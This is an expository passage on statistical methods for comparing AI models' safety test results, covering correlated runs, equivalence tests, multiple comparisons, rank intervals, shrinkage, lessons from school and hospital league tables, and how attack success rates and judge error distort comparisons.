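All the formulas so far assume independent trials. Many safety tests instead repeat a few scenarios many times. For example, running 25 scenarios 40 times each gives 1,000 runs, but they aren't independent, because a model that misbehaves once in a scenario is more likely to do so again in that scenario.

The *within-scenario correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always end the same way. If each run has variance σ², n independent runs have a total variance of nσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for every run paired with each of the other m − 1 runs in its scenario, or n(m − 1)ρσ² in all. The total is

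nσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in brackets is the *design effect*. With 40 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The *effective sample size* is 1,000/12.7, or about 79, which means the 1,000 runs give as much information about the average failure rate as about 79 independent runs would. The standard error is √12.7, or 3.6, times as large as the simple formula gives. If C's and D's results came from two separate sets of 25 scenarios like these, z would fall from 2.05 to 0.58.

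More runs of the same scenarios barely help:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 68 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 79 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 83 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which estimates the correlation from the test scores. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average score and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive if both scores are on the same side of the average and negative otherwise. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the one calculated without grouping. To compare two models on the same scenarios, an evaluator applies the method to the differences between their scores, so any difficulty the models share cancels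 out.

The method needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated data and found that its intervals were too narrow when the dataset was small. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. They also object more broadly to Miller's use of the normal curve for small tests. Even with 100 independent questions, the textbook 95% interval for a single model covered the true score only 92.5% of the time. The methods for comparing two models also had too little coverage in small samples.

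*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how grouping affects real results. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 maths problems, each a variant of some template, and calculated a small model's score on each set. With 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were as wide as with 100 templates and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common correction, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary.

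To fix this, Qiu estimated the correlation from a pilot test on other questions and widened the intervals accordingly, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. But the correction did not work well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. Attack success rates often have the same form, so evaluators should be wary of using the correction on them without checking it first.

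When every run passes, the results contain no information about the correlation between failures, so an evaluator has to get it from another model or an earlier test. If the correlation were 0.3, 1,000 passing runs over 25 scenarios would support an upper bound of roughly 3.7% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if the runs were independent.

### No difference found is not equal safety

A test can fail to find a difference because it has too few items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed items under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −7 to 37 points, with a p-value of 0.38. The two prompts gave different results on only five items, so the difference would not have been significant even if all five had favoured the same prompt.

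Showing that two models are about equally safe requires a different test. The evaluator first chooses a *margin*, the largest difference small enough to ignore. In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator concludes that the models are equivalent if the whole interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each of these limits. With a 5% error level for each test, this amounts to using a 90% interval.

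A regulator usually doesn't mind if a new model is much safer than the old one, so it is enough to use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only that the new model isn't too much riskier. The evaluator subtracts the old model's failure rate from the new one's and checks whether the upper bound on the difference is below the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in risk that everyone agreed in advance to accept.

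Suppose models E and F answer the same 1,000 prompts. Both fail on 30 of them, only E fails on 15 and only F fails on 20. Their failure rates are 4.5% and 5.0%. McNemar's statistic is 0.7, so the test finds no significant difference. The 90% interval for F's rate minus E's runs from −0.5 to 1.5 points. With a margin of 1 point, the evaluator can't conclude that the models are equivalent, or even that F is non-inferior to E. The evaluator needs a longer test to establish either a difference or equivalence.

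Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for planning the number of prompts. If d is the share of prompts on which only one model fails and m is the margin,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

If the true rates are equal, this many prompts give an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority. Singh gives 80% as the chance for equivalence tests, but those have to succeed on both sides of zero, so their chance is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula raises that chance to 80%. For E and F, d is 3.5%, so with a margin of 1 point the evaluator needs 2,164 prompts for non-inferiority and about 3,000 for equivalence. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. If F is actually slightly less safe than E, the evaluator needs more prompts.

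Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one that uses less memory, performs about as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. He also found 145 comparisons in public records where a compressed model scored exactly the same as its baseline. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. Two models with a 5% failure rate may likewise fail on different prompts, so a customer who mostly sends one kind of request may find one model much less safe than the other.

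The choice of margin can decide the result. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allowed a difference of up to 10 points between the two languages and found all 12 models it tested equivalent, although four showed a significant difference. A 10-point margin may be fine for puzzles, but C and D would also easily pass as equivalent under it, even though D fails 1.5 times as often as C. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin at which its data would show equivalence, and rightly treats this as a limit on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence, since any test could "prove" equivalence with a wide enough margin.

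In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how *scaffolds*, the software around a model that organises its work, affect its safety scores. Before testing, Gringras registered a margin of 2 points, within which differences would be ignored. One scaffold, ReAct, lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The difference is significant because the interval excludes zero, and the result is also equivalent because the interval stays within the margin. These findings do not conflict, because the effect is probably real but smaller than the margin.

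About 24% of answers were unsafe without a scaffold, so 2 points is a fairly small change. For model B, with an observed failure rate of 0.1%, an increase of 2 points would mean 21 times as many failures. A margin for rare failures has to be much smaller, so the test needs more prompts. If B and a new model disagree on 0.2% of prompts, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1 points requires about 12,400 prompts. Even that margin would let the failure rate nearly double, and if every release were worse by nearly that much, the risk would keep growing.

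Two systems can also be equivalent on average but differ on particular kinds of risk. Gringras compared three scaffolds with direct use on four benchmarks, and only four of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence within the 2-point margin. A scaffold with several cooperating agents was equivalent to direct use on average, but it scored 2.1 points better on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

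## Ranking many models at once

A table of 20 models contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 models had the same failure rate and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about 9.5 pairs would appear to differ by chance. If each model answered its own set of prompts and the standard errors were equal, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 92%. Most of the false differences would involve models near the top or bottom of the table, the models readers care about most.

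### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of comparisons. The simplest way to limit it is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error level by the number of comparisons. With 190 pairs, a difference counts as a finding only if its p-value is below 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. This holds even though the comparisons aren't independent (each model appears in 19 of them).

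To rank two models in a table of 20, the gap between them must exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting the same gap takes (3.65/1.96)², or about 3.5, times as many prompts. Models C and D from the previous section failed on 4% and 6% of 1,000 separate prompts each. That was enough to rank them as a pair, but in the larger table they would need about 3,200 prompts each.

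Ranking many models is harder when failures are rare. If one model never fails, McNemar's exact test can distinguish it from a second model only if the second fails on at least six of the same prompts. The Bonferroni correction for 190 pairs raises that minimum to 13.

*Holm's method* recovers some of the lost power. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/K, the second with α/(K − 1) and so on, where α is the error level. In general, the k-th p-value must satisfy

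p₍ₖ₎ ≤ α / (K − k + 1)

and the method stops at the first one that doesn't. To see why this is safe, suppose that m of the K pairs are truly equal. Before its first false finding, the method can have accepted only real differences, and there are at most K − m of those. The threshold at that point is therefore no higher than α/m. The chance that any of the m p-values for equal pairs falls below α/m is at most α. Holm's method never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except for quick arithmetic.

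An evaluator can also control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among all findings. The usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/K, and reports the differences with the k smallest p-values. If an evaluator using it at the 5% level typically reports 40 differences, about two of them will be false on average. This is fine for a developer who wants a shortlist of pairs to retest, but it is less suitable for a published ranking, because a customer who cares about one pair can't tell whether the finding for that pair is false.

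Making fewer comparisons also makes differences easier to detect. A regulator who only wants to compare 19 new models with one reference model needs 19 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold falls to 3.01 standard errors. But the regulator has to choose the reference model before seeing the results.

### Rank intervals

Most readers want to know where a model stands, not how it did in 19 separate comparisons. A *rank interval* is the range of ranks a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the scores. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build rank intervals from pairwise tests, using a method that the statistician Sture Holm described in 2013. If rank 1 is the safest, the steps for one model among M are:

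1. Test the model against each of the other M − 1 models in both directions. This gives one p-value for the claim that the other model is safer and one for the claim that it is less safe.
2. Apply Holm's method to the M − 1 p-values for "safer" at the 2.5% level, and separately to the M − 1 p-values for "less safe" at the 2.5% level.
3. Count the models that the tests resolve as safer and add 1. This is the best rank the model could hold.
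4. Count the models that the tests resolve as less safe and subtract that number from M. This is the worst rank the model could hold.

If three models really are safer than this one, it can't rank higher than fourth. So the interval can miss the true rank only if at least one finding is false, and the correction keeps the chance of that below 5%.

Suppose five models each answer 2,000 separate prompts from the same test distribution. P fails on 20, Q on 38, R on 52, S on 76 and T on 120. The gaps between them, in standard errors of the difference, are:

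| | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.38 | 3.81 | 5.81 | 8.68 |
| Q | | 1.49 | 3.62 | 6.69 |
| R | | | 2.16 | 5.32 |
| S | | | | 3.23 |

Without a correction for multiple tests, every gap above 1.96 standard errors would be significant, and only the order of Q and R would be undecided. For four tests at the 2.5% level, Holm's thresholds are 2.50 standard errors for the largest gap, then 2.39, 2.24 and 1.96 for the next three.

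Models P, Q and R had fewer failures than model S. The gaps for P (5.81) and Q (3.62) exceed their thresholds, but the gap for R (2.16) is below its threshold of 2.24. The tests therefore resolve only P and Q as safer than S, so the best possible rank for S is 3. T had more failures than S, and the gap of 3.23 exceeds its threshold of 2.50, so the worst possible rank for S among the five models is 5 − 1 = 4.

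The same steps give these intervals for all five models. The last column uses a stricter correction for the table as a whole:

| Model | Failure rate | Rank interval, one model at a time | Rank interval, all five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 1.9% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 2.6% | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| S | 3.8% | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| T | 6.0% | 5 | 5 |

The third column looks inconsistent because P must be first but Q could be first too. The gap between P and Q is 2.38. It is the smallest of the four gaps used for P's interval, so it must exceed only 1.96, but it is the largest in its direction for Q's interval, where it must exceed 2.50. Each interval has the right coverage for its own model, but the five intervals together don't form one coherent ranking.

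### One model, the whole table or the best few

The one-at-a-time intervals are *marginal*, meaning that each covers its model's true rank in at least 95% of repeated tests. A marginal interval is enough for a customer who has already chosen one model and wants to know its rank. In a table of 20 such intervals, though, up to one could miss the true rank on average. A *simultaneous* set covers all the true ranks together in at least 95% of repeated tests, so it is better for someone publishing the whole table.

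The simultaneous set for the five models comes from applying Holm's method to all 20 directional tests at the 5% level. The seven largest gaps are significant. The eighth, between P and Q, has a one-sided p-value of 0.0086, above the 0.0038 cutoff, so P can no longer be confidently ranked first.

A buyer who only wants to know which models could be the safest can use a confidence set for the best model, which contains the truly safest model in at least 95% of repeated tests. Here the set consists of P and Q, because each of the others tested as significantly less safe than at least one model. The confidence set for the two safest models also includes R.

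*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for all three, based on methods by Mogstad and colleagues. The basic version replaces Bonferroni or Holm with a simulation of how large the largest standardised gap would be by chance, which accounts for the overlap between comparisons. For 20 models with independent scores and equal standard errors, this lowers the threshold for the whole table from 3.65 to about 3.54.

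Their example ranks 37 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by the mathematics scores of their 15-year-olds in the 2018 PISA study. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a marginal interval from 7 to 23. Germany's simultaneous interval ran from 7 to 24. The confidence set for the top five contained 12 countries. The data didn't rule out any of these 12 being in the top five, but that doesn't mean each had a good chance of being there. The ranking was much clearer at the bottom, where Colombia's interval contained only rank 37.

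A reader who has only published scores and standard errors can still build a rougher simultaneous set. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) describes a method that Klein and colleagues published in 2020. The reader widens every interval until they jointly have 95% coverage, then counts how many lie entirely below or above a given model's interval. With 20 models, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

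Neuhof and Benjamini also calculated marginal rank intervals for 45 language models from 2024 and 2025, using votes from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. The votes measure preference rather than safety, but the ranking problem is the same. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had an interval with a single rank. The widest intervals spanned 14 places. About half of the intervals matched those that Arena publishes, and most of the others were wider than Arena's.

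### Bootstrap intervals and ties

Many evaluators calculate rank intervals with the *bootstrap*. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test results, with some results repeated and others left out, and rank the models again. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of a model's ranks is its interval.

Bootstrapping the ranks fails when models are tied. Suppose ten models are equally safe and one of them comes first by luck. The bootstrap samples are drawn from the same lucky results, so that model will usually finish near the top again and almost never tenth. Its interval will be too narrow and will make the model look safer than the others. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks about 66% of the time, while intervals from corrected pairwise tests covered them about 98% of the time.

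Their definition of coverage is strict. If ten models tie for first place, each holds all ranks from 1 to 10, and an interval is correct only if it contains that whole range. Chetverikov and colleagues instead give every tied model the best rank in its group. The strict definition seems right for safety rankings, because readers take a narrow interval as evidence that a model differs from its neighbours.

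When no models were tied, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks about 98% of the time and the corrected tests' intervals more than 99%, so the corrected intervals were wider than necessary. In one simulation with 30 models and ten measurements of each, the corrected intervals spanned an average of 18% of the full range of ranks, compared with 8% for the bootstrap. The bootstrap's coverage was 97% in that simulation but fell to 57% when some of the models were tied. An evaluator doesn't know in advance whether models are tied, and near-ties are likely on a safety test that most models rarely fail, so the corrected intervals are worth using despite their extra width.

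Chandra and Xie explain that the usual bootstrap theory doesn't apply to ranks, because a tiny change in a score can move a model by a whole place. They cite Hall and Miller (2010), who propose drawing smaller samples to fix the problem.

### Why tiers can mislead

The tests distinguish Q from S, with Q safer by 3.62 standard errors, but they don't distinguish Q from R or R from S. "Not distinguishable" is therefore not *transitive*, because two models can each be indistinguishable from a third but distinguishable from each other.

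The psychologist R. Duncan Luce studied this pattern in 1956. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Luce called such an ordering a *semiorder*, in which one item comes before another only if it is ahead by more than a fixed threshold.

A fixed threshold is too simple when some models have much shorter tests than others. Suppose a sixth model, U, fails on 2 of 50 prompts. Its failure rate of 4% is so uncertain that the tests can't separate it from P, S or T, although P is clearly safer than S, and S than T. A semiorder can't represent this pattern. In 1970, Peter Fishburn described a more general structure, the *interval order*, in which the items' intervals can differ in length. One item comes before another only if its whole interval lies below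 the other's.

Testing the difference between two models is more sensitive than checking whether their intervals are separate. If the evaluator uses the same threshold for every pair, "resolved as safer" is still transitive. When A is resolved as safer than B, and B as safer than C, A is also resolved as safer than C, because the standard error of the A–C difference can't exceed the sum of the standard errors of the A–B and B–C differences. The tests therefore produce a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unresolved. For the five models, the simultaneous tests rank seven pairs and leave P–Q, Q–R and R–S unresolved.

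A table with tiers can't show this correctly. If Q, R and S share a tier, the table hides the difference between Q and S. If a boundary separates Q from R or R from S, the table shows a difference that the data don't support.

Rank intervals lose information too. Q ranks ahead of S, since Q could be third only if S were fourth, but their intervals of 1 to 3 and 3 to 4 overlap, which can make the order look uncertain. An evaluator who publishes rank intervals should therefore also publish the list of resolved pairs.

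Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, likewise prefer a partial order to arbitrary tie-breaking. They used about 55,000 human comparisons from Arena to rank models separately for prompts of different lengths. In an example with five models, the rank intervals were narrow for short prompts, but beyond a certain length the data could not order several of them. A single overall ranking would not have shown this difference between short and long prompts.

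### Pulling scores toward the average

Bonferroni and Holm leave the scores alone and demand stronger evidence for each difference. *Hierarchical models*, also called multilevel models, change the scores. They treat the models as members of one population and estimate how much the members really differ. They then pull each score toward the population average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In the simplest version,

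shrunken rate = m + w × (r − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where r is the observed failure rate, m the average across models, s the standard error of r and τ the standard deviation of the true rates. The noisier the score, the smaller w is and the further the score moves.

Suppose the average failure rate is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. One model fails on 4 of 100 prompts and another on 36 of 900, so both have an observed rate of 4%. At a typical rate of 10%, their standard errors are about 3 points and 1 point, which gives their observed rates weights of 0.5 and 0.9. The shrunken rates are 7.0% and 4.6%, with the first pulled further toward the average because it is based on fewer prompts.

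*League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) used this approach for schools, surgeons and regional health boards. HiBayES, a 2025 framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations.

Some statisticians think that shrinkage makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima made this case in 2012. If the models are all about equally safe, the estimate of τ will be small, the scores will move close together and few pairs will look different. The strength of this effect is easy to calculate when all models have the same standard error. Shrinkage multiplies the gap between two models by w but the standard error of that gap only by √w, so a gap of z standard errors becomes one of √w × z. To pass 1.96 afterwards, the original gap must exceed 1.96/√w:

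| Weight w | Gap needed before shrinkage, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 |
| 0.29 | 3.65 |

Shrinkage is as strict as Bonferroni for 20 models when the weight is 0.29, and hardly stricter than no correction when the weight is 0.9. The adjustment depends on how much the models differ, not on how many there are. This is an advantage because adding ten irrelevant models to a table shouldn't make two others harder to compare.

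But shrinkage doesn't guarantee a family-wise error rate. Chandra and Xie argue that Bayesian intervals for ranks can have poor coverage in repeated use, that they depend on a prior nobody has agreed on, and that a continuous prior rules out exact ties. τ is also hard to estimate from a small group. In one set of schools, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated the variance between schools at 4.06, with a standard error of 3.2.

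The disagreement is partly about who will read the results. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter designed their intervals for parents who are choosing between two or three local schools and don't care about the rest. The intervals keep the error rate at 5% on average across all pairs, which can still allow many false differences in a long table. A journalist who searches the whole table for the largest gap needs a guarantee that covers the whole table.

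Shrinkage also moves bad scores toward the average, which is a problem for safety. In the example above, two models each fail on 16% of prompts, but the one tested on 100 prompts gets a shrunken rate of 13.0%, while the one tested on 900 gets 15.4%. If a regulator ranked models by shrunken rates, the developer of a dangerous model would benefit from testing it on fewer prompts. Shrinkage also assumes that nothing known in advance sets a model apart from the others, which is doubtful for a model with a new design or without safety training. A hierarchical model is a good way to estimate typical failure rates, but a regulator should look at the upper bound as well.

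### The record of school and hospital league tables

Governments have published rankings of schools and hospitals for decades, leaving a long record of how well such rankings distinguish between institutions.

New York State publishes death rates after heart bypass surgery for named surgeons, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter looked at 17 of the 87 surgeons in the 1993 tables. Only three had intervals that excluded the state average of 2.99%, two above it and one below. The surgeon with the highest adjusted rate of the 17, at 5.45%, had performed only 222 operations, and his interval of 2.90% to 9.32% included the average.

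The ranks were even less certain than the rates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could place only five of the 17 surgeons confidently in the upper or lower half, and only two after shrinkage. When they ranked Scottish health boards by teenage conception rates, shrinkage again made the ranks more uncertain, although it made the individual estimates more accurate. This follows from the formula above, because shrinkage closes the gaps between estimates faster than it narrows their intervals.

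Other researchers had found that 46% of the New York surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other in a single year, and took this as a reason to doubt the adjustment for patients' illness. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable when the people being ranked perform about equally well.

The tables may also have changed what hospitals reported. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients recorded as having congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Recording patients as sicker raises the expected death rate, which makes the surgeon's adjusted result look better.

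School rankings were no clearer. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analysed results from A-levels, the exams that English pupils take at about 18, at 325 schools and colleges. After adjusting for pupils' earlier exam results, they could not separate about two-thirds of the pairs of institutions, even with intervals designed for comparing a single pair. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) shows a ranking of 266 English secondary schools in which about half of the intervals include the overall average.

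These figures describe past results, but parents need to know how a school will do in the future. *School League Tables*, a University of Bristol research briefing, gives the example of parents choosing a school in autumn 2012. The latest table showed results from 2011, but their child would take the exams in 2018. Many schools in the top quarter in 2002 were below average seven years later.

When Leckie and Goldstein (2009) included this extra uncertainty in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, they could separate "only a handful" of schools from the average and from one another. In a follow-up, *A note on 'The limitations of school league tables'*, Leckie and Goldstein (2011) predicted results for 2016 from eight years of tables, 2002 to 2009, and then from 2009 alone. Using all eight years made the intervals only slightly narrower. The similarity between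 a school's results in different years faded steadily with time, in a way that meant the older results added almost nothing once the 2009 results were known.

Goldstein suggests showing parents probabilities instead of a table. For three Bristol schools, the chances of coming first among them were 44%, 33% and 23%. He also thinks rankings work best for finding schools that deserve a closer look.

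AI evaluators have two advantages over people who rank schools. They can give every model the same prompts, so they don't need to adjust for differences in intake. They can also run a longer test, whereas a school with 190 pupils in a year can't add more. A long enough test could separate models that differ only slightly. Prediction is still a problem, because developers update their models and users bring tasks that weren't in the test.

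## Risk estimates built on different tests

Evaluators can give every model the same prompts, but many published risk estimates come from tests that each developer designed for its own model. If the tests differ, the less safe model can get the lower risk estimate, and a larger sample then makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Suppose model G fails on 1% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, and model H fails on 0.5% and 10%. H's failure rate is half of G's on both kinds. G's developer uses a test in which 90% of the prompts are easy, while H's developer uses one in which half are easy. The measured failure rates are:

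G: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

H: 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.25%

G looks much safer. With 10,000 prompts in each test, the gap is more than eight standard errors, so it would remain significant after any realistic correction for multiple comparisons. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. Each figure is an accurate estimate of the failure rate on that developer's own test distribution, so neither developer made an error.

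Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the estimands are comparable. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its estimand. The comparison of G and H fails the first condition. It is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison fair.

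The estimand for an attack success rate also depends on the attacker's resources and information, and on the rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single result. Studies often leave this rule unclear.

### The rule for counting attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. The new method had a success rate of 89%, and the older one had 31%. For the new method, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful. For the older method, they sampled only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the extra attempts alone could produce a gap this large. A fairer comparison would give both methods 392 attempts.

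Another study reported success rates for 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The success rate was 0.83. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and many of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but some elaborate attacks may work no better than repeating the original request.

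Converting a one-attempt success rate into a many-attempt rate requires the results for each request. Suppose a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. Its success rate is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If each attempt at any request has a 20% chance of success, the rate is 20% with one attempt and almost 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Settings that made the model's answers more random mostly left the one-attempt rate near 20% but raised the 49-attempt rate.

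Using the same rule for both models makes the comparison fair, but the size of the difference still depends on the rule. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts, first with five responses per prompt and then with 150:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses (150 per prompt) | 7.54% | 0.63% | 12 |
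| Prompts with any failure in 5 responses | 13.5% | 1.5% | 9 |
| Prompts with any failure in 150 responses | 27.3% | 5.1% | 5 |

Qwen is 12 times as likely to fail on a single response, but only about five times as many prompts can make it fail within 150 attempts. The first ratio matters more for ordinary users, and the second for defence against a patient attacker. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the ratio between models' failure rates also changed when the definition of failure was broadened to include responses such as gibberish.

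### Invalid prompts and biased judges

Even with comparable estimands, a test can measure the wrong thing. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in the study of 17 methods are harmless, such as a question about "successfully using adult dating apps". The study reported a success rate above 0.80 for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found only one that would clearly break the policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were fine. Answering harmless requests worsens a model's score without making the model less safe.

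A judge can make two kinds of error. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems (α = 0.5). The judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly, yet the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. Its TPR and FPR are therefore 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair, because the judge misses more failures on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

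When failures are rare, false alarms matter most. Suppose one model has a true failure rate of 0.1% and another 0.2%, and the judge catches 90% of failures from both. If the judge's false positive rate is 1% on the first model and 0.5% on the second, the measured failure rates are about 1.09% and 0.68%. The safer model looks worse, and false alarms make up most of both measured rates.

In practice, a judge can be more accurate on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive safe behaviour that judges often mistook for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,000 responses to attacks on four open models. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. These figures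 understate how well judges do on ordinary responses, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which were unusually hard cases. Adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem, since on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong answer.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five versions of the same instructions. Models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between versions on a reading test, but in none on a dialogue test.

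### Correcting for judge error

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can solve the formula for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for failure rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses with correct labels. For the two systems above, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both 0.5.

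The correction needs separate error rates for each model. Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator might use one calibration set for all models. With the average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23, the two systems would get corrected scores of 0.38 and 0.62. The false gap between them would grow from 14 points to 23, because the formula divides it by TPR − FPR.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real data. Two models answered biology exam questions, and the first was truly ahead by 4.8 percentage points. Based on one judge's raw verdicts, it appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which included the true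 difference but was too wide to show which model was ahead.

A method called PPI++ did better and put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ starts from the score in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full test and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction is small and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

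For rare failures, a simpler option is to have people read every flagged response. If a judge flags 50 of 10,000 responses, this takes little work and removes the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to rule out. If people also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, the failure rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, which is more than the 0.5% of responses the judge flagged.

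### A common test or a common mix

When models have been given different tests, the obvious remedy is to give them all the same test. The US standards agency NIST started a programme to do this in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST will supply common data, metrics and scoring, and keep the data hidden from developers.

If both models took the same test, H would beat G whatever the mix of prompts, because H is safer on both kinds. If each model is safer on some kinds, the order depends on the mix. *FormInv* (2026) shows this for mathematics problems reworded in different ways. On one kind of rewording, GPT-4o tied for first of nine models and Claude Sonnet came seventh. On another, Claude Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. The samples were small, but no single ranking would have been right for both kinds.

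The choice of prompts can also make a shared test unfair. If a developer collects prompts that made its last model misbehave, that model will look worse on them than a rival model whose failures nobody collected.

When the tests have already been run, an evaluator can *reweight* the results to a common mix of prompts. The evaluator multiplies the failure rate on each kind of prompt by that kind's share of the mix, then adds the results. With equal shares of easy and hard prompts, G's rate becomes 10.5% and H's stays at 5.25%, so H now correctly ranks as safer.

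Reweighting assumes that prompts of one kind are interchangeable between the tests. If G's "hard" prompts are harder than H's, the result is still wrong. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If G's test had 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, the reweighted rate would have a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for a test with 500 of each, because half the weight falls on only 100 prompts.

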